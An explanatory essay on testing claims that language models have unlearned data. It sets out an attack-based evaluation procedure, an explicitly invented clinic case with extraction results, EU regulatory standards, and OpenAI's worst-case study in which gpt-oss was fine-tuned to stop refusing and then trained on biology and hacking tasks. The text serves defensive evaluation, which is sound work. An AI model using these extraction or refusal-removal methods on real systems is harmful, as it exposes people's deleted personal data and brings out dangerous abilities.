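To check that the developer ran it, they suggest verifiable computation, a family of cryptographic methods for proving that someone ran a given program on given data. This isn't enough on its own, because a developer could run a training step on the substituted batch and prove that it did. The auditor also has to control which data go in. For example, the developer could publish a hash of the cleaned dataset, and the auditor could then draw the order of the batches at random. The developer could no longer pick convenient batches, so it would have to train the model again. The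 auditor would still have to search the dataset for other copies of Bob's record.

Few customers could pay for this, and Thudi and colleagues propose that a regulator whom users trust could pay instead. Someone who has only downloaded the weights can't do any of it. Nor can they check a claim that the developer filtered out certain documents, because that depends on an accurate list of what the developer included. Such lists may become more common in Europe. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, recommends that developers who collect training data from the web define what they collect, keep an inventory, filter out certain categories and date the data.

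### A procedure for testing the claim

Most claims of removal from language models come with neither a certificate nor an audited training run, so the evidence has to come from attacks. It is best to set the claim and the scoring before running the attacks, because a developer who has seen the results will be tempted to adjust one or the other to fit them.

1. Write the claim with all five blanks filled: the information, what the attacker holds, what they already know, their access and budget, and what counts as recovery. Don't exclude attackers by assuming that nobody would bother. The EDPB warns against this in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, because motives are hard to demonstrate and can change.

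2. Choose a clean control. If training one is too expensive, the developer can invent some facts before training and toss a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the data. After the model has unlearned the facts that went in, along with the real ones, the facts that stayed out give the score of a model that never saw them. The developer should add the invented facts early in training, since facts from late fine-tuning can be easier to unlearn.

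3. Show that the attack succeeds on a model known to hide the information. The original model won't do for this, because it hides nothing. A copy that the developer has merely trained to refuse is a simple choice, and Rosati and colleagues' rescaled model would be a harder one. If the attack can't get the information out of such a model, its failure on the unlearned model means very little.

4. Let outsiders attack, with full knowledge of the defence and a stated budget. Developers who choose both the defence and the attack can end up like the designers of PolyProtect, who tested their keys with the same solver that had selected them. If the attacker in the claim has the weights, the outsiders should also try the T and V test, which retrains the model on some facts and asks about others.

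5. Report the worst item as well as the average, and count plain questions among the attacks. In one of Diamant and colleagues' tests, a Zephyr model scored 46% on the ordinary benchmark and 41% under what they report as the strongest attack. The worst result was the one without an attack.

6. Test the version that people will actually use, with the same compression, languages, sampling settings and tools.

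7. Name the events that will reopen the claim. These might include a new version, a leak of the weights or a better attack.

### An invented evidence file

Suppose a chain of clinics has fine-tuned a language model on patients' letters to help staff draft replies. Then 300 former patients ask the clinics to delete their data. A new fine-tuning run takes two weeks and deletion requests arrive every day, so the developers use a quick unlearning method between runs.

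They want to claim that a member of staff can't use the model to find out what any of these patients was treated for. The attacker knows the patient's name and date of birth and can ask 200 questions about each patient, but can't copy the weights. Recovery means picking the right condition from the clinics' list of 40 more often than they could with a model that never saw the patient's letters.

The developers start with one plain question about each patient, and the model never names the right condition. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when

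p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 attempts that all fail, the developers can be 95% confident that a plain question of this kind succeeds less than about 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts. The attempts also have to be independent, because asking about the same patient 300 times would reveal little about the other 299.

None of this bears on a different attack. The clinics hire two outside teams, explain the unlearning method to them and give each three weeks and $20,000. The teams do best by asking the model to finish a half-written letter to the patient and then guessing the condition from what it writes. They run that attack on several models:

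| Model | Right condition, out of 300 patients |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 246 (82%) |
| Trained only to refuse | 213 (71%) |
| Clean control, fine-tuned without these patients | 24 (8%) |
| Unlearned, full precision | 27 (9%) |
| Unlearned and compressed, as installed in the clinics | 57 (19%) |

The 71% result shows that the attack can find hidden information. At full precision, the unlearned model is one point above the control, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. That is a good result, although a true gap of 5 points would also fit the data.

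But the clinics use the compressed model, not the full-precision one, and it scores 19%. The control scores 8% with or without compression. Measured from the control, the installed model has kept (19 − 8) / (82 − 8), or about 15%, of the original model's knowledge, so the claim fails.

The teams also repeat the attack ten times for each patient. For some patients with asthma, the attack gets the condition right all ten times, but it does so on the control as well, because both models keep guessing a common condition. One woman has a rare blood disorder, which the attack recovers nine times out of ten from the full-precision unlearned model and never from the control. She had forty letters in the training data, while most patients had two or three. Because she is one of 300 patients, she can raise the average by at most a third of a percentage point, so her case could not be detected from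 the 9% average.

The clinics can install the control model they already have, which never saw the 300 patients' letters. Before they use the quick method again, they have to repair it, rerun the attacks and check patients with many letters separately. They also agree to reopen the file if they change the compression, connect the model to patient records or lose a copy of the weights, or if someone publishes an attack that gets more than 71% out of the refusing model.

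### The EU's test for an anonymous model

European regulators already have a test for claims of this kind. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) responds to the Irish regulator, which asked when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and the earlier breach shouldn't affect its later use.

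Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For the rest, regulators have to consider how likely it is that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model, and how likely the model is to reveal that data in its answers, whether or not anyone is trying to get it. Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person concerned, taking into account the means reasonably likely to be used, which is the GDPR's usual standard. Regulators also have to consider people who were never meant to have access to the model.

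The test matches much of the procedure above. It covers the person most at risk, not only the average person, and it allows lighter testing for a model that only employees can reach than for one that anybody can download. The EDPB also reminds regulators that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. It wants the developer's records to show who tested the model, when, how, how extensively and with what results. If the records don't convince a regulator, the regulator may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

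But the EDPB's opinion puts no number on "insignificant". The clinics' 300 plain questions couldn't rule out a success rate of 1%, which would be 10,000 people in a model trained on a million patients' records. The EDPB also doesn't ask developers for a clean control, or for evidence that their attacks work on a model that contains hidden information.

The opinion still stands, but it refers regulators to the latest guidance on anonymisation, which the EDPB's draft of July 2026 would update. The draft keeps the word "insignificant" and makes clear that the likelihood need not be zero. The law may change too. On 21 October, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position that would open up personal data for AI training, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. If that became law, some developers might have less need to claim that their models are anonymous.

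### Arguing that a model lacks a capability

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms write them, and AI researchers have borrowed the idea. One kind argues that a model lacks the ability to cause some serious harm, even if a user tries hard to misuse it.

This is very close to a claim of removal and has the same weak point, since the testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model has. So besides low scores, the argument needs evidence that the tests measure skills an attacker would need, that the testers got close to the best the model can do, and that attackers won't do much better after the release.

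OpenAI gathered evidence of this kind in 2025, before it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked the larger one. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. The company first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. It then trained the model further on biology tasks with a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

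On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the attack it did better than human experts. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this ability. The attacked model still did much worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the attacked model reached the level it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below that level. On the company's own biology tests, the attacked model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. On further tests they ran with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory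 Group reviewed the results and concluded that the attacked model had not reached High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

Few developers have published a test this thorough, and it covers several steps of the procedure. Wallace and colleagues described the attacker and the budget and reported each test separately. The jump from zero to above expert level shows that their attack can bring out abilities hidden by a model's refusals. Their comparison with other companies' open models was also cautious, because they didn't fine-tune those models and so probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

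It falls short in other ways. OpenAI's own staff carried out the attack, on a nearly finished version of the model rather than the released one. The comparison with o3 also doesn't show how far below High the attacked model was. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry, so the gap may have been small.

The result also depends on what attackers could do in August 2025. Training methods have improved since then, and attackers can now use much stronger models to produce training data. If someone found a better attack on gpt-oss today, OpenAI could update its conclusion but could not take back the weights.

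### Matching the evidence to the harm

Suppose 1,000 people a week ask a model about something it was meant to forget, and 1% of them get the answer. If the model runs on the company's own servers and the company fixes the fault within two weeks, 20 people will have seen the information. If the weights are public, about 520 people a year will see it for as long as people keep using the model. The company can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants the information will keep the old one.

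The evidence should therefore depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model, as well as on how bad a leak would be. This is one reasonable way to set the standard:

| Result of a leak | Developer can withdraw the model | Developer can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, such as a few lines of a novel | Benchmark, plus ordinary questions in the users' languages | Also compression and retraining on a few examples |
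| Serious harm to one person | Attacks by outsiders, with the worst-placed person reported | Retraining without the person's records, with an audit of the process |
| Harm to many people | Attacks by outsiders with a large budget, repeated regularly, and monitoring of use | Filtered training data with an audited record, and attacks by outsiders that include further training |

Withdrawing a model stops further leaks, but someone who has already learned a colleague's diagnosis from it will still know it. So when a leak could seriously harm one person, the evidence needs to include attacks by outsiders, even if the developer keeps the weights private. In the bottom right corner, even the full set of evidence may not be enough, because an attacker with enough text can teach a filtered model what it lacks. The developer then also has to argue that this teaching would be difficult, or that the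 model would add little to what people can already get elsewhere.

The obvious objection to requiring all this evidence is its cost. Training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as Diamant and colleagues point out, so nobody will train a second one to serve as a control. A clinic can't hire two outside teams every time a patient asks it to delete a record. If regulators insisted on this evidence, small developers might stop publishing models, and companies might quietly ignore deletion requests because honouring them was too expensive. Patients could then be worse off than they would be with imperfect unlearning and a cheap test.

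This is a good argument against applying the bottom row of the table to everyone, but it is less convincing against the cheaper tests, which catch many failures. Compressing a model, translating the questions and retraining on ten examples take little time or money. The expensive parts can also serve many requests at once. The clinics in the example could test their unlearning method twice a year, when they fine-tune a new model anyway and get a clean control at no extra cost. Developers who start from the same open model could share the cost of outside attacks.

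The objection is strongest for a small developer that wants to publish the weights of a model that could do serious harm if misused. The developer may be unable to afford the evidence, and sharing costs may not help if nobody else uses the same model. Its size doesn't reduce the danger to the public, so being unable to pay is a reason to keep the weights private or to leave the dangerous material out from the start. For a less dangerous model, the developer can publish the weights with the results it has and state that nobody has tested the removal against further training. Buyers can then decide whether to pay for that test themselves.
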